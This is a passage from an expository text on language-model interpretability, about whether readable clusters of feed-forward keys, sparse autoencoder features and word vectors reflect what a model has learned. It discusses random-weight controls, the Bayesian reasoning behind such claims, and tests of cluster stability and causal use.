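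$$\mathrm{FF}(x)=\sum_i f(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i,$$

where $x$ is the contextual vector at one position and $f$ is a function such as ReLU. The key $k_i$ works like a filter, but it needs no window of several words, because the contextual vector can already contain information about earlier words. A filter in Kim's network has one weight for each class, while a key has a whole vector, the value $v_i$, which the layer multiplies by the score and adds to its output.

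Geva and colleagues studied a language model with 16 layers and 4,096 keys in each. They chose ten keys per layer at random. For each key, they collected the 25 sentence beginnings from the training text that activated it most, and one expert looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25. The experts found at least one pattern for all 160 keys, an average of 3.6 per key, and the patterns covered 65% to 80% of the examples. In the lower layers, most patterns were simple, such as a shared last word. In the upper layers, they were more often topics, such as television shows.

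A key doesn't always correspond to one meaning. For one key in the fifth layer, 21 of the 25 examples end in *press*. Some are about pressing a button and others about journalists, so they mainly share a word form. The requirement of three examples out of 25 is also lenient. Geva and colleagues argue that such repetition would be unlikely in random sentences, but they didn't have experts annotate random sets to check.

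They also tested the values by multiplying each $v_i$ by the model's output vectors. This gives every word in the vocabulary a score for how strongly the value promotes it as the next word. They compared the top-scoring word with the actual next word in the example that most activated the corresponding key. The two almost never matched in the first ten layers, but agreement rose to 3.5% in the upper ones. A word drawn at random would match 0.0004% of the time.

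That baseline is too easy to beat, because some words are far more common than others. *The* is roughly one in twenty words of English text, so a value that always promoted *the* would match about 5% of the time without any connection to its key. Pairing each value with the top example of a different key would be a better control.

Values can be clustered like word vectors, and the interactive tool LM-Debugger (2022) offers such clusters. Units with similar values promote similar next words, although their keys may respond to quite different inputs. This is the reverse of the groups in the Yelp filter, where different phrases activated the same filter. But even a readable cluster of values would describe only a small part of a prediction. Geva and colleagues found that a typical input activates hundreds of keys per layer. In at least 68% of cases, the top word for the layer's combined output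 wasn't the top word of any single value.

Later work on newer models found far fewer readable keys. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025), one annotator looked at ten highly activating texts for each of 50 feed-forward units from a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and found no clear pattern for 36 of the units. The number was 35 for a sparse autoencoder, so the additional network hardly helped by this measure. The annotator didn't know which method each unit came from.

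The difference between 160 readable keys out of 160 and 14 out of 50 probably reflects different questions as well as different models. Geva and colleagues asked for any pattern that recurred in three of 25 examples, while the annotator in the later experiment had to judge the unit as a whole. The *press* key has two patterns by the first standard, but someone applying the second might call it a simple detector for one word.

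The sparse autoencoder did slightly better than the feed-forward units on an automatic test. A language model described what activates a unit, then used that description to predict the unit's activity on other texts. The autoencoder scored 0.782 and the feed-forward units scored 0.710. Keeping only the ten strongest feed-forward activations for each token raised the feed-forward score to 0.772. Randomly initialized feed-forward layers scored 0.679, not far below the trained ones.

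Ye and colleagues also tried editing features to change single facts about an entity, such as a country's continent. Editing the feed-forward units changed the intended fact in only about 1% of cases, and editing the sparse autoencoder's features did so in 0.2%.

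## Whether readable groups come from the model or from the method

Feed-forward layers with random weights scored almost as well as trained ones on Ye and colleagues' automatic readability test. Random layers have learned nothing, so learning can't explain their score. Similarly, people can name many of the groups researchers have found in word vectors, contextual vectors and filters, but it is often unclear whether those groups come from training.

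### An argument in three steps

Researchers rarely spell out why a readable cluster is evidence about a model. The reasoning usually goes something like this:

1. People can read the clusters.
2. Readable clusters would be unlikely unless the model had organized language by those categories.
3. So the categories are in the model.

Step 1 is an observation, and often a solid one. Dalvi and colleagues' annotators, for example, judged 87.1% of the BERT clusters they saw to be meaningful. Step 2 carries most of the weight, and it is really a claim about probabilities. Let $C$ be the hypothesis that the model has organized language by a certain category, and $R$ the observation that people can read the cluster. Bayes' rule then gives

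$$\frac{P(C\mid R)}{P(\neg C\mid R)}=\frac{P(C)}{P(\neg C)}\times\frac{P(R\mid C)}{P(R\mid\neg C)}.$$

Suppose $P(R\mid C)$ is 0.87. If people could read only 10% of the groups that arise without such a category, a readable cluster would multiply the odds in favour of the category by 8.7. If they could read 80% of those groups, it would multiply the odds by only 1.09, which is almost no evidence. The percentage of readable clusters is therefore hard to interpret without the same percentage for a comparison group.

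A readable group can arise in several ways without the category, and each needs its own comparison. Step 3 is also vague, because "in the model" could mean that a gap surrounds the group, that training produced it, or that the model uses it.

### Small regions are often readable wherever they lie

Dalvi and colleagues divided about 210,000 word occurrences into 1,000 clusters, so a typical cluster covers a small part of the space. If nearby vectors belong to similar words, any region that small will contain similar words, wherever its boundary runs. A narrow strip cut from anywhere in a rainbow has nearly one colour, and people could name most such strips, although a rainbow has no gaps. (The evenly spaced temperature words also split into halves that were easy to name.)

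A control for this would be to pick word occurrences at random, ignoring the clusters, and group each with its 209 nearest neighbours, which gives groups of the usual size. Raters would see these groups mixed with real clusters, without knowing which were which. The two sets should also match in how many different words a group contains, since repeats make naming easier. If raters could name 87% of both, the algorithm's boundaries would add nothing to readability. If they could name 87% of the clusters and 50% of the random groups, the algorithm would have found regions that are easier to name than random ones, although these regions could be dense without being separate from their surroundings.

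The closest published test uses random directions in place of random centres. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, represented each of 624,712 sentences by one BERT vector, the final vector of the classification token. A neuron here is one of the vector's 768 numbers. For a sample of neurons, they listed the ten sentences with the highest values in one of four text collections. For a sample of random directions, they listed the ten sentences with the highest inner products. Two annotators looked for a property that at least three of the ten sentences shared, without knowing whether a list had been drawn at random:

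| Ten sentences | Both found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest on a neuron (25 lists) | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Highest along a random direction (33 lists) | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random (29 lists) | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Random directions produced readable lists as often as neurons did, so a readable list is no evidence that a particular neuron in BERT has its own meaning. On average, a single annotator found a pattern in about a third of the random lists. This shows that readers don't see patterns everywhere, but also that relying on one reader is risky. The number of patterns found also varied widely between annotators, from fewer than 0.6 per list to 1.6.

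Bolukbasi and colleagues suspected that the top sentences resemble each other because they are neighbours in the full space. For each top sentence, they made one histogram of its inner products with its ten nearest neighbours and another of its inner products with the other top sentences. They measured the overlap by taking the smaller and larger count in each bar, then dividing the sum of the smaller counts by the sum of the larger ones. For example, the counts (2, 3, 0) and (0, 3, 2) have an overlap of 3/7, or 0.43. The overlap averaged 0.026 for readable lists and 0.010 for unreadable ones, and they conclude that the patterns come mainly from local similarity. The difference supports this, but an overlap of 0.026 is tiny. Either most top sentences are less alike than true neighbours, or the histograms contain too few values to overlap much.

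Neighbourhoods around chosen centres can also be readable. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) recorded which features of a sparse autoencoder were active in each of 30,000 snippets of text, then collected the snippets whose active features overlapped most with those of a seed snippet. Many of the resulting groups had a clear theme, such as political summits and the cities that host them. The procedure doesn't look for boundaries between groups, so the themes don't depend on them. Asking raters to compare such groups with real clusters would come close to the full control.

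The compact-region objection assumes that similar words are close together, but a model with random word vectors would put *Monday* near *Tuesday* only by chance. So even if random neighbourhoods turned out to be as readable as clusters, training could still have put similar words near each other. The objection counts against the claim that the space is divided into these particular categories.

### What stays readable with random weights

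If training produced the similarity, an untrained model should not yield readable groups. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using sparse autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to about seven billion parameters. People read a sparse autoencoder's features much as they read clusters, by collecting the tokens that activate each feature and asking what those tokens share.

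Heap and colleagues compared each trained model with three versions that had random weights:

- In one version, they replaced every weight, including the stored token vectors, with random numbers. The numbers had the same mean and variance as the trained weights they replaced.
- In another, they did the same but kept the trained token vectors at the input and the matching output weights.
- The third was Pythia's actual starting point, saved before the first training step.

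They also ran a control that kept the trained weights but gave each occurrence of a token a fresh random input vector, so the model could not recognize two occurrences of *cat* as the same word.

As in Ye and colleagues' test, a language model first described what activates a feature. It then used that description to judge which marks were correct in further examples with marked tokens. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen correct example gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. Heap and colleagues scored 100 features from each autoencoder.

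In the largest model, the trained and random versions had overlapping results, and only the control with random input vectors scored close to chance. At 70 million parameters, the random versions scored relatively low, but the gap between trained and random versions narrowed as the models grew. This fits an earlier result, which Heap and colleagues cite, that such scores clearly distinguish trained from random single-layer transformers.

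One possible reason for the effect of size is the number of features. The autoencoders grow with the model, and those for the largest one have more than 180,000 features each. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so every token could have its own feature. Many features from the random versions do look like single-token features, responding to *trainers*, *papers* or *small*, for example. A description such as "the word *trainers*" is easy to apply, so the feature gets a high score.

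A random network can support these features because it still treats the same token similarly each time. Suppose a vector $x$ is a combination of a few active features out of many, $x=Dz+\varepsilon$, where $z$ lists the feature strengths, the columns of $D$ are their directions and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx=(WD)z+W\varepsilon.$$

The same features are active with the same strengths, and only their directions have changed. Real networks also have nonlinear steps. In experiments with artificial data, Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks may also add this kind of structure, but they did not determine which effect explains the Pythia results.

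They did find a difference between trained and random models in how many tokens a feature responds to. If $q_t$ is token $t$'s share of a feature's total activation over its top examples, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_t q_t\log_2 q_t.$$

A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to four tokens has an entropy of 2 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models. In the random versions, it tended to be lower and didn't rise in the same way. With random weights, descriptions scored worse for features that responded to more tokens. The trained model also had features that responded to many tokens and still fitted their descriptions.

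So step 2 fails for groups that contain a single word, because these are readable without any training, but it may still hold for groups of many different words. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score doesn't prove that sparse autoencoders have found something learned, not that the autoencoders find nothing in trained models. Very small autoencoders on a model with a billion parameters also got readability scores similar to those of the standard ones, even though they reconstructed its activations much worse.

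### Categories that span many words

Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, ran a random-weight control and got almost the opposite result. They read a token's vector by keeping only the sign of each number in it. For 175 categories, such as animals, emotions and professions, they picked 50 example words and asked whether those words agree in sign more than the rest of the vocabulary. Their score for one position $d$ in the vector comes to

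$$S_d=\frac{1+\lvert p_d-q_d\rvert}{2},$$

where $p_d$ is the share of the category's words with a positive number in that position and $q_d$ is the share among all other words. If 90% of the animal words and 40% of the others are positive, the score is 0.75, which is the threshold for calling a category detectable.

With random weights, hardly any category passed:

| Model | Score, trained | Score, random weights | Categories detected, random weights | Groups found without labels, random weights |
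|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.801 | 0.608 | 0 of 175 | 0 of 200 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.763 | 0.603 | 0 of 175 | 0 of 200 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.844 | 0.679 | 11 of 175 | 1 of 200 |

The one group that turned up without labels contained *widely*, *itched*, *installed*, *EqualTo* and *adding*, which have no obvious theme.

The random-weight scores are above 0.5 partly because each is the best of thousands of positions, and some position will separate almost any set of words a little. To measure this effect, Nalagatla and colleagues repeated the search in the trained models with randomly chosen sets of 50 words. In 95% of cases, the best position scored below a limit of 0.631 to 0.651, depending on the model. The random-weight scores for Qwen and Gemma are below that limit, so chance can explain them. Mistral's is slightly above it. Nalagatla and colleagues suggest that similarities between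 the input vectors survived the random layers, but if those vectors were random too, it isn't clear where the similarities came from.

Their result is compatible with that of Heap and colleagues because the two tests measure different things. A feature for the single word *trainers* can score well on a test of whether a description predicts when the feature is active, but it can't pass a test that requires 50 different words to have something in common. Nalagatla and colleagues also gave the model each token by itself, so no group could consist of repeated occurrences of one word. In a random network, *dog* and *horse* start with unrelated vectors, and random layers have no tendency to bring them together.

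A random-weight control also depends on which weights are random. In the trained Gemma and Qwen 3.5 models, the stored token vectors were enough to detect all 175 categories before any layer had processed them. The version of Pythia that kept its trained token vectors might therefore pass the sign test even though all its layers were random. A pass would still show that training had produced the categories, but it would be evidence only about the token vectors, not the layers above them.

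The search without labels, which is also relevant to compact regions, starts with the neighbourhood of one token. The neighbourhood of *France* contains Paris, Rome, Spain, Germany and some French words, and a reader might reasonably call it "European places". Clustering within the neighbourhood then splits it into a group of words for Paris and a group of neighbouring countries. A group counts only if its signs agree more than those of a comparison group of the same size.

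This procedure produced between 37,327 and 682,323 groups per search in the trained models, too many for anyone to read. Nalagatla and colleagues validated them automatically by checking that a group's sign pattern distinguishes its members from other words. This is good evidence that the members agree in sign, but it doesn't show that people could name most of the groups. The comparison with random weights also used only one set of them per model.

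### One neuron on several text collections

Even if training produced a group, its label may be wrong, because researchers see only a selection of text. Bolukbasi and colleagues noticed this with neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. In text from the website Quora, the sentences that activated the neuron most were questions about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they were sentences that began with dates and reported historical events. In novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase. Each list by itself would have suggested a simple and convincing label. Across the four collections in the study, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

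The collections occupy different parts of BERT's space, so the sentences furthest in a given direction come from a different region in each collection. Outliers add to the problem. In the Quora collection, the 1% of sentences furthest from the rest filled 48% of the places in the neurons' top-ten lists. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top sentences for 56 neurons. But the conflicting labels remained when Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the most distant 1% or 10% of sentences, so outliers don't fully explain them.

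A simple linear classifier could tell with high accuracy which text collection a BERT vector came from. If a researcher clustered Quora questions and Wikipedia passages together, the algorithm could find a real gap between them, but the gap might exist only because the sample lacked the kinds of text in between. Dalvi and colleagues clustered news from a single year, so their clusters describe how BERT arranges that kind of text. Repeating the clustering on novels or conversations would show which groups also appear there.

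Some directions keep a meaning across collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences of each collection into five bands by a neuron's activation, and checked whether a token became steadily more or less frequent from band to band. If the order of the bands were random, a pair of neuron and token would show such a trend with a probability of 2/5!, or 1.7%. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of pairs showed one. In all four collections, 1.9% of pairs did, compared with about one in 13 million if the four orders were random and independent.

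This is evidence against the view that neurons have no consistent meaning, but a random order is too weak a comparison. Even a random direction may be related to sentence length, for example, and many words become steadily more common in longer sentences. The same test on an untrained BERT would be a better baseline.

### Changes in the text

A group can also depend on which documents were used in training. In *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, Antoniak and Mimno (2018) repeatedly trained word vectors on slightly different versions of the same collection. They found that the distances between a word and its nearest neighbours are highly sensitive to small changes in the training text, and that including specific documents can make a substantial difference. This instability is worse for small collections.

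Antoniak and Mimno motivate their work with the example of someone who wants to know how different communities talk about *marijuana*, and trains word vectors separately on sports news, science questions from Reddit and court opinions. One of the resulting lists of nearest words includes *steroid*, *testing* and *suspensions*. A few articles about one scandal might be responsible for this list, even though it looks like a finding about how sports journalists write.

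Antoniak and Mimno advise never relying on a single set of vectors, and averaging over bootstrap samples instead. A bootstrap sample contains as many documents as the original collection, drawn at random with replacement. About 37% of the original documents don't appear in a given sample, because the probability that a document is never drawn from a collection of $n$ is $(1-1/n)^n\approx 1/e$. A neighbour that depends on one document will therefore be missing from the vectors trained on many of the samples.

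The same procedure works for clusters. Retraining can rotate the whole space, so one should compare the clusters' members rather than the positions of their centres. If a cluster of ten words shares eight with its best match in another sample, also of ten words, the overlap is eight shared words out of 12 distinct words, or 0.67. A researcher could report this figure for every cluster and mark the words that often change groups.

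Whether instability refutes a claim depends on what the claim is about. A claim that English-language journalists associate two words should still hold if a few documents are removed from the corpus. A claim about one trained model doesn't have to, because that model uses the vectors it has, even if they are accidental. Stability also doesn't prove that there is a gap between groups, since k-means can split an evenly filled line into the same halves every time.

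Bolik and colleagues studied a different kind of instability. They didn't retrain anything, but added adjectives to a phrase and recorded how the set of active features changed at the noun. If features work like a list of properties, *yellow shovel* should activate the features of *shovel* plus some for *yellow*. The share of features lost is

$$\frac{\lvert F(\text{shovel})\setminus F(\text{yellow shovel})\rvert}{\lvert F(\text{shovel})\rvert},$$

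where $F$ is the set of features active at the word *shovel*. If 40 features are active for *shovel* alone and 30 of them remain for *yellow shovel*, the share is 0.25. In 200 such sequences with up to five adjectives each, Bolik and colleagues found a substantial mismatch between how much the feature sets changed and how little people would say the concept had changed.

Some change is expected, because a contextual vector is supposed to reflect its context. Autoencoders with a fixed number of active features, like those Heap and colleagues used, also have to drop an old feature for every new one. But this can't explain all of the change, because in artificial data built from known features, wide autoencoders without such a limit mostly kept the old features when a new one was added. A group of texts that share active features may therefore depend on wording that readers consider unimportant.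 Bolik and colleagues also grouped words by shared features, and the groups matched human categories no better than groups based on the model's ordinary vectors.

### Random groups as a control

A group may also seem to matter merely because dividing data always produces some differences between the parts. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, included a control for this. They clustered inputs by which parts of the model contribute to the answer. For every input, they estimated the contribution of each connection between components, reduced the result to 20 numbers and ran k-means. For each cluster they then looked for a circuit, a small set of connections that can reproduce the model's answers on its own. They measured its faithfulness as

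$$f=\frac{m(\text{circuit})-m(\text{empty})}{m(\text{full})-m(\text{empty})},$$

where $m$ is how strongly the model prefers the right answer to a wrong one. If $m$ is 4 for the full model, 3 for the circuit and 0 when every connection is disabled, the faithfulness is 0.75.

For comparison, they divided the same inputs at random into the same number of groups and found a circuit for each group. One of their mixtures for GPT-2 contained two tasks, continuing a repeated sequence and completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". Each of the seven k-means clusters contained inputs from only one task. The circuits for these clusters worked well on their own task and hardly at all on the other. Circuits from the random groups worked on both tasks, so the division between tasks came from the clustering and not from splitting the data.

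The results were less clear for variants of a single task. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants and found seven in which neither variant's circuit worked properly on the other. The clusters kept the variants apart in all seven pairs, and the clusters' circuits showed a clear division in four and a weaker one in a fifth. But random groups also showed a division in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, the clusters had no consistent advantage over random groups.

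Without the control, five out of seven would have looked like a strong result. Random groups might show a boundary if one variant is harder for every circuit to reproduce. Within tasks, Rai and colleagues also helped the clustering by setting K to the known number of variants, because the gap statistic had split the inputs too finely. They treat the clusters as hypotheses about how the model works, a more modest conclusion than step 3.

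### True clusters and their purposes

Even with all these controls, people could still disagree about whether a group is a "true" cluster. Hennig (2015), in *What are the true clusters?*, argues that the question has no answer until the researcher states a purpose. He lists 13 properties people may want in clusters, including small distances inside a group, a typical member that represents it well, stability, and dense, connected regions. Some of these properties conflict. If users of an image collection see one picture per group, each picture should resemble the rest of its group, which may require splitting regions that have no gap. A biologist looking for species may need to accept large differences within a group, so k-means would be a poor choice.

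Hennig points out that most clustering methods "implicitly define their own truth". For example, when a ring of points surrounds a ball of points, k-means cuts the ring into pieces. Someone who wants the members of a group to be close together has no reason to keep the ring whole, because the two most distant points in the data lie on opposite sides of it, but people often use this example to show that k-means fails.

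He distinguishes constructive aims, where people divide data because the groups are useful, from realist aims, where they want to discover a structure that already exists. *Clustering strategy and method selection*, a paper from the same year, makes the same distinction. Dalvi and colleagues chose to make 1,000 clusters for readers' convenience, which is a constructive aim. Describing those clusters as concepts that BERT has learned is a realist claim and needs other support.

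Hennig is a constructivist and thinks people always help decide which categories count as real. But he follows the philosopher Hasok Chang, who takes reality to be whatever isn't subject to one's will. This suggests that for a useful grouping in a language model to also be real, the model would have to treat items on the two sides of a boundary differently, whatever the researcher's purpose. Experiments could then prove the researcher wrong. For example, Gupta and colleagues' experiment on weekdays counted against the idea that the circle also represents the time of day.

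One could test a boundary more directly by moving a vector in small steps from the centre of one cluster to the centre of the next. If the model's scores for the possible answers change abruptly near the boundary, that supports the view that the clusters are separate categories in the model. If the scores change at a steady rate, the difference in the model is probably a matter of degree. Scores are better for this test than probabilities, because softmax can make a steady change in scores look like a sudden jump.

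A category can be real without a gap separating it from others. Hennig gives the example of men and women, who may answer an attitude survey so similarly that their answers form no separate clusters. A model could likewise use the difference between favourable and hostile reviews while its vectors run continuously from one to the other. A gap can also exist without being useful to the model, as with Quora questions and Wikipedia passages. We therefore need separate evidence that a group is a real category, that a gap separates it from other groups, and that the model uses it.

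To test whether a model uses a group, the effect of changing that group should be compared with the effect of a change of the same kind and size to something else. Nalagatla and colleagues made this comparison by reversing signs while the model was running. When they reversed the signs that mark a category, the scores of the category's words fell by 5 to 22 points on average, depending on the model. Reversing random positions or another set of positions had no such effect. The removal tests on BERT-like models lacked an equally close comparison.

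| Claim | Control | Result that would support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Separated | Run the same algorithm on a single smooth cloud with the same overall spread, and repeat the clustering on text from another source | The real data have a much emptier region between the groups than the smooth cloud does, in text from both sources |
| Learned | Run the same procedure on the same text with random weights, once with trained word vectors and once without, and let people rate all the groups without knowing their origin | Readable groups of many different words appear after training and not with fully random weights |
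| Used | Remove or alter what marks the group, and compare this with an equally large change to another group that the model links to the same answer | The output changes more than in the comparison, and in the way the category predicts |
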